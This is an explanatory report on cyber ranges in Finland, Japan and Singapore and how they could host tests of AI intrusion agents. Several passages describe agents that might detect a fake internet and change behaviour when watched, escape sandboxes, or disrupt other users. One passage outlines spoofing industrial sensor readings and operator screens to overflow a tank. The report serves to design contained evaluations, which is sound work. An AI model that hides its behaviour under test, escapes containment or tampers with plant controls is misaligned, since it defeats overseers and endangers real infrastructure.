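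The copy also includes software updates. If the range has its own update servers, the organisers decide which fixes are available. They can withhold the fix for a publicly known flaw, so the defenders face something like a zero-day, a flaw that nobody can patch yet. This works less well for testing an AI agent, because the model's training data may have described the flaw. The test would then show whether the agent can exploit a known flaw, but not whether it can find new ones.

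Simulated users keep the network busy. Karjalainen and Kokkonen call for their activity to include web browsing, video streaming, office files and email. Some of these users' computers can also take part in an attack without the users' knowledge.

Finally, RGCE imitates organisations. Jamk (2025) reports that it contained patient record systems, hospital pharmacies and home care systems for a national healthcare exercise in November 2025, and that a water exercise a month later disrupted treatment plants and meters. The Legal Register Centre's *National cyber exercise targeted online services familiar to citizens* describes another exercise, which attacked copies of Suomi.fi identification, the service Finns use to log in to public services. Karjalainen and Kokkonen want several organisations on the range at the same time, because an attack on an electricity company or an internet provider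 also harms its customers.

Jamk's *CyberSec4Europe, Flagship 1 Cyber Security Exercise, 1/2021* reports a total of more than 6,000 virtual machines for the simulated internet and organisations together. That is enough to copy how the internet works, but only a tiny part of what is on it. Researchers who mainly need large-scale emulation have other options, such as Japan's StarBED.

### Why real malware can run there

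Malicious software often has to contact its operator's server before it does anything, so it may sit idle on a network isolated from the internet. RGCE can direct traffic for the attackers' domain name to an internal server that the red team controls, passing it through imitation internet providers on the way. Vatanen's design also includes a ready-made botnet (a group of infected machines under one person's control) and places where attackers can fake the address they are sending from.

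Isolation also keeps the exercise legal. Vatanen points out that Finnish criminal law punishes possessing malicious software in order to disrupt data systems. The government's proposal for the law excluded academic and scientific use. A company testing a commercial AI product may be in a less clear legal position than a university, so it would need legal advice first.

The barrier needs some openings, and Vatanen proposes two "airlocks". One lets security products reach their makers' online services, and the other lets participants bring in files. The file airlock should not rely on a network connection, so that nothing can leak out through it. The airlock for security products could be a starting point for connecting an AI model, though the operator would have to decide what else to let through.

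RGCE uses public internet addresses, so an attack that escaped from the range could reach the real machine at the same address. The web server in the KYPO example has a private address, 10.10.20.5, and the public internet doesn't carry traffic to private addresses. An agent on RGCE would therefore need a stricter barrier than an agent on a small KYPO network.

### Who runs RGCE and who pays for it

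JYVSECTEC began in 2011 as a development project funded by the EU and private companies, according to Vatanen. Jamk's *Cyber attacks may call for government-level decision-making* (2025) reports that development since then has cost nearly €25 million. That sum covers expertise as well as equipment, but is still about ten times the final cost of Estonia's Open Cyber Range.

RGCE has hosted Finland's national cyber exercises since 2013, Jamk reports. Jamk's *Cyber Security* reports that the implementation programmes of the national cyber security strategy name RGCE as responsible for carrying out cyber exercises. The Ministry of Transport and Communications also has a cooperation document with Jamk that promotes yearly exercises, according to Jamk's *Ministers from different sectors visited the national cyber exercise in Jyväskylä* (2026). The state therefore relies heavily on the range, although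 a civilian university owns it.

Much of the recent money comes from bodies concerned with shortages and breakdowns. The National Emergency Supply Agency (Huoltovarmuuskeskus)'s *Digital world enables continuous cyber security training for critical sectors* describes a project that ran from August 2022 to June 2026 and extended RGCE for logistics, water supply and finance. The agency is now paying for a manufacturing environment together with Jamk. Its *Valmistavan teollisuuden kyberuhkiin varautumiseen vahvistusta uudella harjoitusympäristöllä* (2026) explains that companies will be able to rehearse a cyberattack on a factory without stopping real production. The Ministry of Education and Culture is funding a project on international cyber security research from 2026 to 2028.

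Finland holds four national exercises a year, known as KYHA, for different groups of users. In 2026, municipalities and operators of critical infrastructure took part in February, central government in May and the security authorities in September. More than 120 officials took part in the May 2025 exercise. JYVSECTEC organised the 2023 central government exercise with the Security Committee and the Ministry of Transport and Communications (Jamk, 2023). The state's director of cyber security and Kokkonen, who heads Jamk's Institute of Information Technology, led another exercise that year (Jamk, 2023).

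Companies use RGCE too. Keskimaa, a retail cooperative, and the mobile operator Telia have held an exercise there on preventing and preparing for attacks.

### Research on trainees and traffic

The best-documented research on RGCE is about teaching. *Review of Pedagogical Principles of Cyber Security Exercises* (Karjalainen and Kokkonen, 2020) covers how people learn in such exercises, and Karjalainen's dissertation tried to measure that learning. In one study, master's students defended a fictional company, whose security they had designed earlier in the course, in an exercise that lasted about two working days. The researchers asked 86 participants to rate their knowledge of 44 topics before and after the exercise.

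Participants reported significant learning in 36 of the topics, but this is weak evidence. Only 21 of the 86 completed the questionnaire. They filled it in after the course, so their "before" ratings came from memory, and nobody tested their knowledge.

The researchers chose not to score participants during the exercise because they thought people would start chasing points instead of doing the job. That is reasonable for a class, but someone testing an AI intruder would have to add scoring, and the agent might chase points too.

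RGCE can also produce data for intrusion detection research. Its operators can capture traffic at different layers of the network and could label it from the red team's records, as researchers did with the Locked Shields data. Kokkonen co-wrote requirements for such datasets in 2019. An anomaly detector learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm when something differs. On RGCE, though, normal traffic comes largely from programs that simulate users. A detector could learn the patterns in those programs' traffic and then raise many false alarms in an office full of people, so researchers should also test it on real office traffic.

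### Would an AI agent behave normally there?

RGCE would let a tester start an agent outside the target company, whereas AISI gave its agents a foothold inside. The agent would have to find the company, choose a way in and set up its own servers. But an agent may also use the internet for help, such as to search for an error message, read a software manual or download a tool. The table compares these activities with Vatanen's design and the public descriptions of RGCE.

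| What the agent may try to do | What the range offers |
|---|---|
| Find the target's servers | Imitation name servers and public addresses |
| Run its own servers | Possible if staff set aside machines for it |
| Read about the target | Only the pages that the organisers have written |
| Deceive staff by email | Email works, but somebody has to play the staff |
| Install standard software | Update servers, with versions that the organisers choose |
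| Download an unusual tool | Staff have to bring it in through the airlock |
| Search the web or read manuals | Not among the internet services that Vatanen lists |

The gaps matter less for people than for AI agents. A human attacker in an exercise can usually look something up on a separate laptop or ask a colleague, but an agent has only the connections the tester gives it. If it spends an hour trying to reach a code-sharing site that doesn't exist on the range, the test will underestimate its ability to attack the company.

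The agent might also notice that the internet is fake. Language models are trained on a great deal of the real web, so one might be suspicious of a famous news site with only 20 articles, or a well-known company's certificate signed by an unknown authority. An agent that suspects it is being tested may become more careful or take more risks, and the tester couldn't easily tell how it would have behaved otherwise.

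Giving the agent live web search would solve only part of the problem. The real internet has no trace of the fictional company, so it would contradict the simulated one. Search queries could also carry information out of the range. A safer approach would be to copy manuals, software packages and common attack tools into RGCE before the test and host them on a local site.

Testers could check how much the imitation internet's gaps matter by running the same agent against the same company with and without this local library. They should also count how often the agent tries to reach something the range doesn't include. If it rarely does, and the library hardly changes its results, the gaps probably don't matter much for that model.

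The shared internet also makes it harder to rebuild the range between runs. An agent may leave accounts, messages and files on the imitation websites as well as inside the company, and the next agent could find them. Two agents running at once could also interfere with each other. Vatanen says a range should be easy to reset and proposes a modular structure, which might let staff restore the websites without rebuilding the routing. Giving each agent a separate copy would keep their runs apart but would need many more machines.

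### Can outsiders hire it?

JYVSECTEC sells exercises to companies and offers research and development services on RGCE, so a foreign laboratory could ask for a quote. Tiedejatutkimus.fi lists the service and a contact but no prices or conditions. A tester would probably get access to one of the fictional companies rather than to copies of government systems.

Outside organisations can also use RGCE through a joint project. In January 2021, RGCE hosted Flagship 1, an exercise for the EU project CyberSec4Europe. Its 36 participants, from 22 organisations, investigated an attack on a fictional company. They all took part online because of the pandemic, so participants don't have to be in Jyväskylä.

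The same project worked on connecting ranges. *Technical specification for federation of cyber ranges*, a master's thesis, had already set out 17 requirements for a network that links ranges such as RGCE. A laboratory with its own range might use such a link to attach a private company network to RGCE's internet. The agent would then attack a target it had never seen, while JYVSECTEC supplied the surrounding internet. The operators Jamk interviewed wanted to cooperate but considered linking ranges technically difficult.

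JYVSECTEC may be open to a project on AI agents. In its profile on b2match's *North European Cyber Days 2026*, the website of a networking event in Oslo, Jamk says it has focused on applying AI and data analytics since 2017. AI was also a target for the first time in the September 2026 national exercise. A joint project would suit a test of AI intruders better than an ordinary booking, because JYVSECTEC would have to add scoring, a library of manuals and tools, and a way to reset the websites.

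## What do Japan's StarBED and CYDER offer?

The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a state research institute, runs both StarBED and CYDER. StarBED is a large collection of servers in Ishikawa, on Japan's west coast, that researchers can borrow and connect into almost any network they like. The servers come empty, and researchers build everything on them themselves. CYDER is a training programme in which staff of public bodies and essential services practise responding to a cyberattack in a prepared scenario. It used StarBED's servers in its early years.

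### Five generations since 2002

StarBED opened in April 2002 with 512 servers. According to NICT's *What's StarBED5*, it was meant to let research groups share one large test network instead of each building their own. The project has since gone through five generations.

| Generation | Start | Main focus | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarBED1 | 2002 | Large internet experiments | 512 (2002) |
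| StarBED2 | 2006 | Radio networks imitated over cables | 1,070 (2010) |
| StarBED3 | 2011 | New kinds of network and their security | 1,398 (2014) |
| StarBED4 | 2016 | Phones, sensors and their physical surroundings | more than 1,000 (2018) |
| StarBED5 | 2021 | Mixing simulated, emulated and real parts | 256 (since 2023) |

In April 2023 NICT introduced 256 new servers at StarBED, and no older ones remain in service. Descriptions of StarBED as having more than 1,000 machines, such as the one in *Report of the Third Global Experimentation for Future Internet (GEFI 2018) Workshop* (2019), are therefore out of date. NICT's *StarBED Equipment* lists 56 processor cores and 512 GB of memory for each new server, or about 14,300 cores and 131 TB in total. That is more than the 1,398 machines of 2014 had, which an older edition of the same page puts at 11,700 cores and 60 TB.

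### From empty servers to a running experiment

*StarBED and SpringOS Architectures and Their Performance* (Miyachi, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2012) explains how an experimenter uses the testbed. NICT has replaced all the servers it describes, but the steps still show how a testbed of physical machines works. Suppose a tester wants to build the six-machine company from the KYPO example.

The tester first reserves six servers. SpringOS, NICT's control software, keeps a database of all the machines. It assigns a server to each role in the experiment and locks it so nobody else can take it.

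Next, the tester installs the operating system and programs by hand on one server, which serves as a template. SpringOS copies that server's disk to a file server, then writes the copy to every machine that needs it. During the copying, each machine runs a small temporary system that doesn't use the disk. The example company would need at least one template for Linux and two for its versions of Windows.

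The tester then connects the machines without recabling them, because every server is already wired to a central switch that can divide its connections into separate virtual networks, called VLANs. The tester writes a short file that puts the web server in one VLAN and the office machines in another. SpringOS checks that the tester has reserved those machines, then configures the switches. A server that acts as the router belongs to several VLANs.

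Finally, the tester writes a list of commands for each machine. A coordinating program sends out the lists and can make the machines wait until all are ready. For example, it could start the imitation office traffic on every machine at the same moment and collect the log files at the end. The commands travel over a separate management network, and a firewall normally cuts the experiments off from the internet.

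Since April 2023, experimenters have been able to use CyReal, which is more automated. According to NICT, the user describes the operating systems, virtual machines and network, and CyReal builds them on StarBED's servers. It can also connect emulated machines to a simulation or a real device. A tester could use it to copy a water company, with real office software and simulated pumps.

### Physical or virtual machines?

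Most of the ranges described so far run their targets mainly as virtual machines. StarBED instead gives users "bare metal" servers, which are whole physical computers with nothing else running on them.

StarBED's physical servers can make a test more realistic. Windows could run directly on a server or in a single layer of virtual machines, so the credential protection that AISI had to switch off on Zero Energy could probably stay on. NICT's *StarBED Features and Advantages* argues that experiments on real equipment are more accurate. That is true for features that depend on the hardware, but a reused password is just as useful to an intruder on a virtual machine. Agents on separate servers also don't compete for processors.

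Giving each of the company's six machines its own server would waste capacity. The 256 servers would hold only 42 copies of the network, and a web server that needs 2 GB of memory would occupy a physical server with 512 GB. With virtual machines, each server could hold two complete KYPO sandboxes, or 512 across the testbed. Disk space sets that limit, since a sandbox takes 197 GB and a server has 480 GB. A tester could compromise by using physical servers for the machines whose protection matters most, such as the account server, and virtual machines for the simulated staff and routers.

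Physical machines also take longer to clean between runs than virtual ones. In 2010, Miyachi and colleagues needed about 26 minutes to write a small Linux system to 128 servers. The time grew steadily beyond 16 servers, probably because the file server couldn't keep up. Today's equipment should be faster, but a tester would have to measure it. Rewriting the disk also may not remove everything, because an intruder with administrator rights on a physical machine may be able to alter its firmware, the software stored in the machine's own chips. An intruder inside a virtual machine would first have to break out of it.

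Other users may rearrange StarBED's servers between two rounds of tests. The WIDE Project, a Japanese internet research group, developed a way to save the network layout and software of a whole experiment and restore them later. This would help a tester who wants to test next year's models on the same range.

### Who can use StarBED, and on what terms?

NICT's *Utilization Procedure* opens StarBED to researchers from industry, universities and government who sign a research contract with NICT. It has no nationality requirement, but the detailed instructions and forms are in Japanese. Use is free in principle under a joint research contract, according to NICT's guide for outside users, but users pay for their own equipment and connections. Users normally own the results they achieve alone.

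The application includes a research plan and a draft contract. According to NICT's testbed guide, last revised in 2022, approval takes about a month for a single institution and up to three months if several institutions take part or the work involves personal data. A university testing a model with its developer could therefore wait up to three months.

NICT allocates the servers in six two-month periods a year, and requests are due about two weeks before each period. Two months would be enough for more than 30 consecutive runs of the length that GPT-6 Astra typically needed on Zero Energy. All StarBED projects end by 31 March, the end of the Japanese financial year, and users who want to continue must reapply.

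Researchers can publish their findings if they credit StarBED and send NICT a copy, and they must tell NICT before issuing a press release. These terms are generous compared with those for the military exercises at CR14.

The testbed has also hosted security exercises. NICT's *History of StarBED Project* lists a series of contests called Hardening, set in a virtual online shop, from 2012 to October 2025, and practical classes for a university security programme. Companies and Japan's national computer emergency response team took part in the 2015 contest, according to NICT's *Utilization Examples*.

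Under NICT's terms of use, in force since April 2023, users are liable for any damage their data or programs cause to NICT or anyone else, so a tester would be liable if an autonomous AI agent escaped and attacked a real company. Users also need permission to connect their own equipment or let another organisation use the testbed, and they may not use it purely for profit. A company that wants to test a commercial product would have to show that the work is research.

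Another clause lets NICT use some of the data that users store or transmit, within limits the user has agreed to, and share it with other users. That is reasonable for network speed measurements, but records of how an AI agent broke into a network are more sensitive, so the tester should exclude them from the agreement before signing.

NICT's support staff work from 10:00 to 17:00 on weekdays. An agent may run all night or over a weekend, so the tester would need their own people or software to watch it and stop it.

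A tester could connect StarBED to an AI model over the internet, but only with NICT's agreement. Under NICT's connection rules of April 2026, users of its direct network links should avoid connecting them to the internet, and should ask first if an experiment requires it. A tester could propose a monitored gateway that reaches only the model developer's servers. Running a model inside StarBED would be difficult because the published specification lists no graphics processors, which large language models need to run at a useful speed. The tester could ask to connect a suitable machine.

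StarBED's long-term future is less clear. *NICT総合テストベッドの今後の方向性* (Nagano, 2026) reports that organisations used NICT's testbeds 208 times in total between the 2021 and 2025 financial years. NICT now plans a "B5G Innovation Testbed" for next-generation mobile networks. Its planned functions include large, repeatable network emulation and trials of technologies that use language models. Nagano's examples range from disaster simulation to smart homes but do not include AI attackers. A tester planning a multi-year project should ask how long the 256 servers will stay available.

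### How CYDER trains public bodies

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications started CYDER (Cyber Defense Exercise with Recurrence) in the 2013 financial year. Two years later, it used StarBED to copy an office network for several thousand employees, with support staff playing the attackers, according to its *CYDER（実践的サイバー防御演習）の概要* (2015). NICT's National Cyber Training Center has held the CYDER courses since the 2017 financial year.

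CYDER's legal basis is an amendment to the law that governs NICT, together with the government's cybersecurity strategy. NICT's *実践的サイバー防御演習事業（CYDER：CYber Defense Exercise with Recurrence）の推進* lists the eligible organisations as ministries, local governments, certain public corporations and operators of critical infrastructure. In autumn 2016, 1,119 people from 560 organisations attended 30 sessions for local governments, against a target of 900. NICT planned more than 100 sessions for 2018, which would train roughly 3,700 people at the 2016 average of about 37 per session.

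NICT's *実践的サイバー防御演習 CYDERのご案内* describes four courses:

| Course | Level | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-CYDER | Introduction | Self-study online |
| A | Beginner, with close support | One day in class |
| B | Intermediate, with problems to solve | One day in class |
| C | Nearly advanced, close to real conditions | Two days in class |

Trainees spend two to five hours preparing online before a class, then work in teams of up to four on a scenario based on a real incident. Each team has its own copy of an organisation's network, with firewalls, web and mail servers, office computers and a separate research network, as the ministry's *実践的サイバー防御演習「CYDER」* explains. The team has to notice the attack, investigate, limit the damage, report to managers and restore the systems. The exercise assumes that an outside security company will help, so trainees also practise working with one.

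CYDER trains people to respond after an intruder has got in. Its attacks are staged, and a network that only has to contain the traces of an attack may have no working route for a new intruder. An AI agent tested there could fail for that reason. A tester would have to add real weaknesses and check that somebody can exploit them.

NICT used to write each scenario and build its network by hand. In April 2018 it introduced CYDERANGE, which generates both automatically and adapts them to the trainees. NICT's *サイバー演習自動化システム“CYDERANGE”の開発と実運用の開始* calls this a world first and predicts large savings, but a product announcement is weak evidence for either claim. Automatic generation would still be useful for testing AI agents because it could produce variants that a model hasn't seen. Those variants would have to be equally difficult, though, and CYDERANGE adjusts its exercises to suit the trainee.

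In autumn 2025 NICT tried fully online classes for local government employees. Each local government could send one person to the beginner class and one to the intermediate class. NICT (2025) said it had designed the classes to be as effective as the classroom version, and asked participants to fill in a questionnaire afterwards. NICT would have to give online and classroom participants the same test to find out whether they learned as much.

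### Can companies and universities borrow the training platform?

NICT created an alliance called CYNEX to share its security data and training material. Its 2021 plan, *サイバーセキュリティ統合知的・人材育成基盤 CYNEX(サイネックス)の構築について*, lists a budget of ¥8.52 billion from one year's supplementary funds and ¥700 million for the next year. The plan included a large computing environment for exercises, so CYDER may no longer depend on StarBED.

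One of the alliance's four groups runs the Cyber Range Open Platform (CYROP), which gives companies and schools access to exercise scenarios and a system for running them remotely (Inoue, 2025, *日本のサイバーセキュリティの結節点 “CYNEX”*). NICT supplies the material, and the members teach the courses. Members can train their own staff or pay a licence fee to sell courses to others.

In 2026 the alliance had 108 member organisations, according to NICT. The largest group, with 86 members, appears to be for training. Another seven organisations belong to what is probably the group for testing with real data, which would be a more natural partner for research on AI agents. The alliance already offers more than training exercises, since NICT also lends 33 organisations STARDUST, a platform for luring and analysing targeted attacks.

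Membership wouldn't automatically allow a company to attack the platform with an AI agent. The agreements are for training, and a remote classroom system has to stay available to other members during a test. An agent that broke out of its sandbox could disrupt their courses or find the answers to their exercises. StarBED is therefore the better place to run the attack, and CYROP's scenarios could be a starting point for the test network if NICT agreed.

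NICT's cybersecurity institute also has an AI Security Research Center. The name could refer to work on attacks against AI systems, defences that use AI, or AI attackers, so it isn't evidence that anyone has run an intrusion agent on StarBED. An outside tester should ask the centre and Japan's AI Safety Institute about existing or planned tests before applying, since any joint project on the testbed must include a NICT researcher. The standard contract limits that researcher's role to improving the testbed, so a tester who wants help with AI security would have to negotiate it separately.

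## Which of Singapore's ranges are open to researchers?

Singapore has three facilities, each with its own owner and rules for visitors. The armed forces run CyTEC, a range for training cyber defenders. The National University of Singapore (NUS) runs the National Cybersecurity R&D Laboratory (NCL), which provides computers for security experiments. The iTrust centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) has small working copies of water and power plants.

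NCL and iTrust work with outside researchers, while CyTEC mainly serves the military, government agencies and the companies that run essential services. All three have supported a yearly national exercise, in which the defenders faced AI agents in November 2026.

### CyTEC and the SAF Digital Range

The Cyber Defence Test and Evaluation Centre (CyTEC) dates from 2015 and trains the cyber units of the Singapore Armed Forces (SAF). Trainees defend virtual networks against staged attacks of varying difficulty. The Ministry of Defence's *Fact Sheet* (2022) explains that CyTEC later added attacks on operational technology (OT) systems, because an intruder who gets into any connected system could reach the rest of the SAF's network.

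CyTEC has various virtual industrial systems. Trainees can also use a live connection to control the physical water and power testbeds at SUTD, which the military and iTrust developed together. This would be a sensible design for testing an AI intruder, because the office network can be virtual, which makes it easy to copy and rebuild, and only the last stage of the attack needs a real plant. But the link between the two sites must carry only the traffic that controls the testbeds, or the agent could use it as another way out.

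On 27 February 2026, the ministry announced an upgrade of CyTEC and a larger project, the SAF Digital Range. MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the first phase of the Digital Range will start operating in 2026 with the upgraded CyTEC. The E in CyTEC now stands for "Experimentation" instead of "Evaluation". The upgraded CyTEC is meant to copy real networks more closely and use AI to build complex scenarios at scale.

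CyTEC has experimented with AI agents in digital forensics, the study of traces that an attack leaves. The agents look for unusual activity and do repetitive parts of the investigation. They assist defenders, so these experiments don't test AI intruders.

People from outside the military already train at CyTEC. In 2022 it gave staff from national agencies a three-day course before the first national exercise. The 2024 course lasted six days, split between training at CyTEC's base in Stagmont Camp and a workshop by the software company Splunk. Participants came from organisations such as Singapore Airlines, the port operator PSA and several power companies. The ministry expects the upgrade to allow more complex projects with agencies, infrastructure owners and commercial companies.

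Foreign armed forces will be able to connect remotely for joint exercises. That could help with events such as the ASEAN Regional Cyber Exercise. CNA's *Singapore warns technology becoming 'actor in its own right'* (2026) reports that Singapore was due to host the first one in 2026. Singapore has also hosted the British-led Defence Cyber Marvel, which ran on Estonia's CR14 instead of Singapore's own range. MINDEF's *Singapore’s Digital and Intelligence Service Participates in Multilateral Cyber Defence Exercise* (2026) records that a Singaporean team took part.

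None of these arrangements is for independent research. A university or AI developer would probably need a joint project that the ministry wanted for its own purposes, and the ministry would have a strong say in what they could publish.

### The National Cybersecurity R&D Laboratory

NCL is the obvious place for an outside researcher to start. NUS established it in 2015 and launched it publicly in February 2017 with S$8.4 million from the National Research Foundation, a government funding body. According to OpenGov Asia, a foundation official called it a "shared national facility" for researchers, government agencies and industry. About 20 projects were using it at the launch, on subjects such as cloud storage and the security of urban transport.

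Published figures for NCL's size differ, probably because the older ones count virtual machines and the recent ones count physical servers. Lee (2017), in *New S$8.4m national cybersecurity lab launched at NUS*, reported that the laboratory had more than a thousand computers. Out-Law's *Singapore launches cybersecurity lab in university* reported that it could simulate more than a thousand, and that capacity would triple by the end of 2017. The national Cyber Security Agency (CSA) gives 300 nodes, and a job advertisement from April 2026, copied in Academic Jobs' *Software Engineer, National Cybersecurity Research & Development Lab* (2026), gives "300+". A node is normally one physical server, so the lower recent figure doesn't mean the laboratory has shrunk.

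That gives NCL slightly more servers than StarBED, which has 256, but the number of servers is a poor measure of computing power. The advertisement also shows that the laboratory was hiring a software engineer and still receives funding from the government's cybersecurity research programme.

NCL's *Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise (CIDeX) 2023* lists the services on offer:

- virtual machines and whole physical servers
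- graphics processors (GPUs)
- environments that replay known cyberattacks
- support for hacking contests and exercises

NCL's GPUs could matter most for testing AI intruders, since StarBED's published specification lists none. A tester might be able to run a model with published weights inside the laboratory, next to the target network, without connecting to a developer's servers. The tester would first have to ask how many GPUs NCL can spare, because the largest models need several at once.

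The replayed attacks follow the same steps every time, so a tester could run one before a test starts to check that the sensors record what they should. They can't replace an AI agent in the test itself because they don't react to what the defenders do.

NCL can also imitate ordinary users. NCL (2022) describes a small experiment in which ten virtual machines browse a website at random, as dozens or hundreds of people might. An eleventh machine controls them, and a monitoring server collects measurements from the website. The experimenter can choose the type of bot and its task. A copy of an office network would also need logins, file sharing and email, which intruders often imitate.

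Experimenters in that demonstration logged in through a website based on OpenStack, the cloud software that KYPO needs. A tester who has written a KYPO scenario might therefore be able to run it at NCL instead of building a cloud, if the OpenStack versions match and NCL gives KYPO the administrator rights it needs. CSA says NCL provides "repeatable and controllable" environments, which would meet the first of the eight requirements, but a tester should still build the same sandbox twice and compare the copies.

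In 2017, the laboratory also had a large collection of malware for research and teaching. Testers could use samples from it to check defensive software, but should keep the collection out of the agent's reach. An agent that found ready-made attack tools on a neighbouring server would score higher than its own skill warranted, and could do more damage if it escaped.

Foreign researchers may be able to use NCL. When it opened, NUS said that researchers in Singapore and abroad would be able to collaborate and share data and resources there. NCL (2024) describes its users as universities, government bodies and industry. Because its main purpose is to support research in Singapore, a foreign group would probably do best to find a partner at a Singaporean university. It would help to ask at the start about fees, liability, the right to publish, and whether NCL allows attacks that no human directs.

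NCL's staff took part in Locked Shields, a live exercise, in 2024. NCL lists five datasets in its public repository.

### Attacking a real water plant at iTrust

SUTD and the Ministry of Defence set up iTrust in 2012. Its testbeds include a water treatment plant, a water distribution network and a power grid. They are much smaller than full-scale systems but have working equipment, so an attack can physically overflow a tank or cut power.

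In a typical plant, sensors measure quantities such as the water level in a tank. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are small industrial computers, read those measurements and switch pumps and valves on or off. Operators watch the process on a screen. An attacker can interfere at any of these points. For example, if the controller receives a false reading that the tank is nearly empty, it keeps the pump running until the tank overflows. If the attacker also falsifies the operators' screen, they don't see the problem.

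Researchers who study such an attack record the sensor readings, the state of every pump and valve, the network traffic between the machines, and the exact times each attack starts and ends. They can then measure how long the attacker takes to change the physical process, how long the defenders take to notice, and how long the plant takes to recover. A separate sensor that the attacker can't reach is useful because the plant's own records may contain false readings.

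The researchers also need a long record of the plant running without attacks, because water levels and pressures rise and fall in normal use. iTrust often runs its testbeds continuously for several days, with and without attacks, and shares the data for free with researchers worldwide.

An AI agent should attack such a plant in two separate sets of runs. In the first, it would start in the office network and have to reach the industrial equipment. In the second, it would start next to the controllers, so these runs would measure its industrial skills even if it got stuck in the office network in the first set, as Mythos Preview initially did on AISI's Cooling Tower range.

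### Why a tank takes longer to reset than a virtual machine

A tester can replace a virtual machine with a clean copy, but nobody can do that with a tank of water.

Suppose a tank normally holds 60 cm of water and overflows at 100 cm. If its pump raises the level by half a centimetre a minute, an attacker who takes control of the pump needs 80 minutes to make the tank overflow. Draining it back to 60 cm at the same speed takes another 80 minutes. If staff then spend 20 minutes checking the controllers, each run takes three hours and ten runs take 30 hours, not counting the time the agent needs to break in. Ten simulated tanks could overflow at the same time, and resetting each one would only mean changing one number.

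The controllers need to be checked because an intruder may have altered their program, and refilling the tank to the right level wouldn't undo the change. Equipment also wears out, and a pump that has run dry may need repair. The tenth run may therefore take place on a slightly different plant from the first, even if everyone follows the same procedure.

A tester could do most of the runs in simulation, then repeat a few on the real plant to check that the simulation isn't missing anything important. The real plant should also have safety devices that work without the network, such as an overflow pipe and a manual power switch, so that the agent can't disable them.

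The free data has the same problem as KYPO's published scenarios, because a model may have trained on it. Sensor readings alone wouldn't help an agent much, but an explanation of which controller runs which pump would save it a lot of searching. A tester could change the equipment's names and addresses, but the pipe layout would be harder to change.

SUTD's newest testbed, Cyber5G, copies a mobile phone network. SUTD and the military launched it in November 2025. MINDEF's *Factsheet on Cyber5G Testbed* says SUTD developed it with three companies, including Nokia, and that it covers the whole network, from the central systems to the radio equipment. Researchers and industry partners can use it to design and test security tools without disturbing a live network. *AI JOINS THE FIGHT IN NATIONAL CYBER DEFENCE EXERCISE* (Quek, 2025) adds that universities, agencies and companies can hold exercises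 and training there.

Researchers can get iTrust's data fairly easily. Permission to attack its physical testbeds is harder to get, because someone has to supervise the equipment and because the Ministry of Defence helped found the centre and develop the testbeds. Outside testers would probably have to negotiate a joint project with iTrust, and possibly with the ministry.

### The Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise

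The military's Digital and Intelligence Service and CSA have organised the Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise (CIDeX) every year since 2022. CyTEC helps prepare the participants, while iTrust and NCL support the exercise itself. Blue teams from government agencies and companies defend office networks and attached testbeds against a live red team.

The first edition lasted two days. MINDEF (2022) reports that the teams defended one office network and three industrial testbeds, for water treatment, water distribution and electricity. The next three editions were larger:

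| Edition | Participants | Organisations besides the two organisers | New features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | over 200 | 24 | Gas pipeline, 5G and airport testbeds |
| 2024 | over 200 | 26 | Rail and cloud testbeds |
| 2025 | over 250 | 33 | All 11 critical sectors, AI tool for planning attacks |

The sectors in 2025 included energy, water, transport, banking, healthcare and the media. Attacks disrupted a 5G network, the power supply and rail services. According to SUTD's *Cyber-Defence Exercise Incorporates Real Combat Intelligence for Realistic Training* (2025), participants practised finding the source of an attack, telling normal from malicious activity, removing malware and blocking the attackers' addresses.

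CIDeX is a worse test of attackers than Locked Shields could be, because its blue teams don't defend identical networks. If an agent broke into a rail network but failed to break into a water plant, the cause could be differences between the networks, the defenders or luck. The organisers would need several copies of at least one network to tell which.

### How AI entered the exercise

AI has had a different role in each edition since 2024. That year's cloud testbed contained working AI models, which were probably targets in an otherwise human attack. According to MINDEF's *Over 200 Participants Tackle Cyber Threats at Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise 2024* (2024), the testbed taught defenders about the weaknesses of AI models and the threats to systems that use them. The phrase "AI-driven threats" in Foo's *CYBER DEFENDERS TAKE ON NEW THREATS IN CLOUD AND AI* (2024), an article in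 the military magazine Pioneer, sounds like a reference to AI attackers but probably isn't.

In 2025, the exercise's organisers used an AI tool from CyTEC to plan the attacks. The tool suggested routes into the networks, which the planners developed into realistic scenarios, according to MINDEF's *AI-Enabled Capabilities and Collaboration with Industry Elevate Defence of Critical Infrastructure* (2025). Staff from six government bodies launched the attacks. They had also planned the exercise, so they knew the networks well, as the Locked Shields red team does.

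In the 2026 edition, Singapore's defenders faced hundreds of attacking AI agents that could take control of a simulated network within hours, according to Kong (2026), *Annual Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise features AI cyberthreats for the first time*, a report for the broadcaster CNA on 19 November. The organisers also gave defenders AI tools to help them prepare. The phrase "for the first time" in the title supports the view that the AI in 2024 was not an attacker.

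CIDeX 2026 is thus an early case of a national exercise that combined AI attackers with human defenders, which AISI's ranges lacked. Kong's description covers only what the agents could do, not how many of them succeeded against the defenders, which models they used or how much help they had from people. "Hundreds" could mean a large group working together on one network or a few agents on each of many copies of it, and the defenders would face a different task in each case.

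The "within hours" figure would be most useful if the organisers had measured it on a network without defenders, because they could then compare it with the time the same agents needed during the exercise. If the agents took much longer or often failed, the difference would measure what the defenders achieved. Even a short public summary with these figures would help fill the gap that Zero Energy left.

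An outside research group is unlikely to get a blue-team place in CIDeX, because the participants are mostly Singaporean agencies and companies that run essential services. Technology companies have taken part as suppliers. In 2025, AWS, Google Cloud, Check Point, Dragos, Fortinet and Splunk suggested attack scenarios and contributed to the training. An AI developer might also be able to join as a supplier, as OpenAI did at Crossed Swords.

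### Singapore's plans for testing AI models

The government has also decided to pay for more AI testing under a new cybersecurity strategy, which Senior Minister K Shanmugam launched in October 2026, as reported in CNA's *New Singapore cybersecurity strategy to tap 'best available' AI models*. Singapore will evaluate and adapt the best available models instead of developing its own for every purpose. It will also invest in "harness engineering", which means developing software that connects a model to the tools and data it needs. This should make it easier to replace one model with another.

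The plan is for models that help defenders, but much of the work would carry over to testing intrusion agents. For example, a harness that lets the same tools work with several models also lets a tester compare those models fairly. Shanmugam said that agents were already getting into systems without permission, citing an Australian government statistics portal in September. If Singapore expects such attacks, it has a reason to study them on its own ranges.

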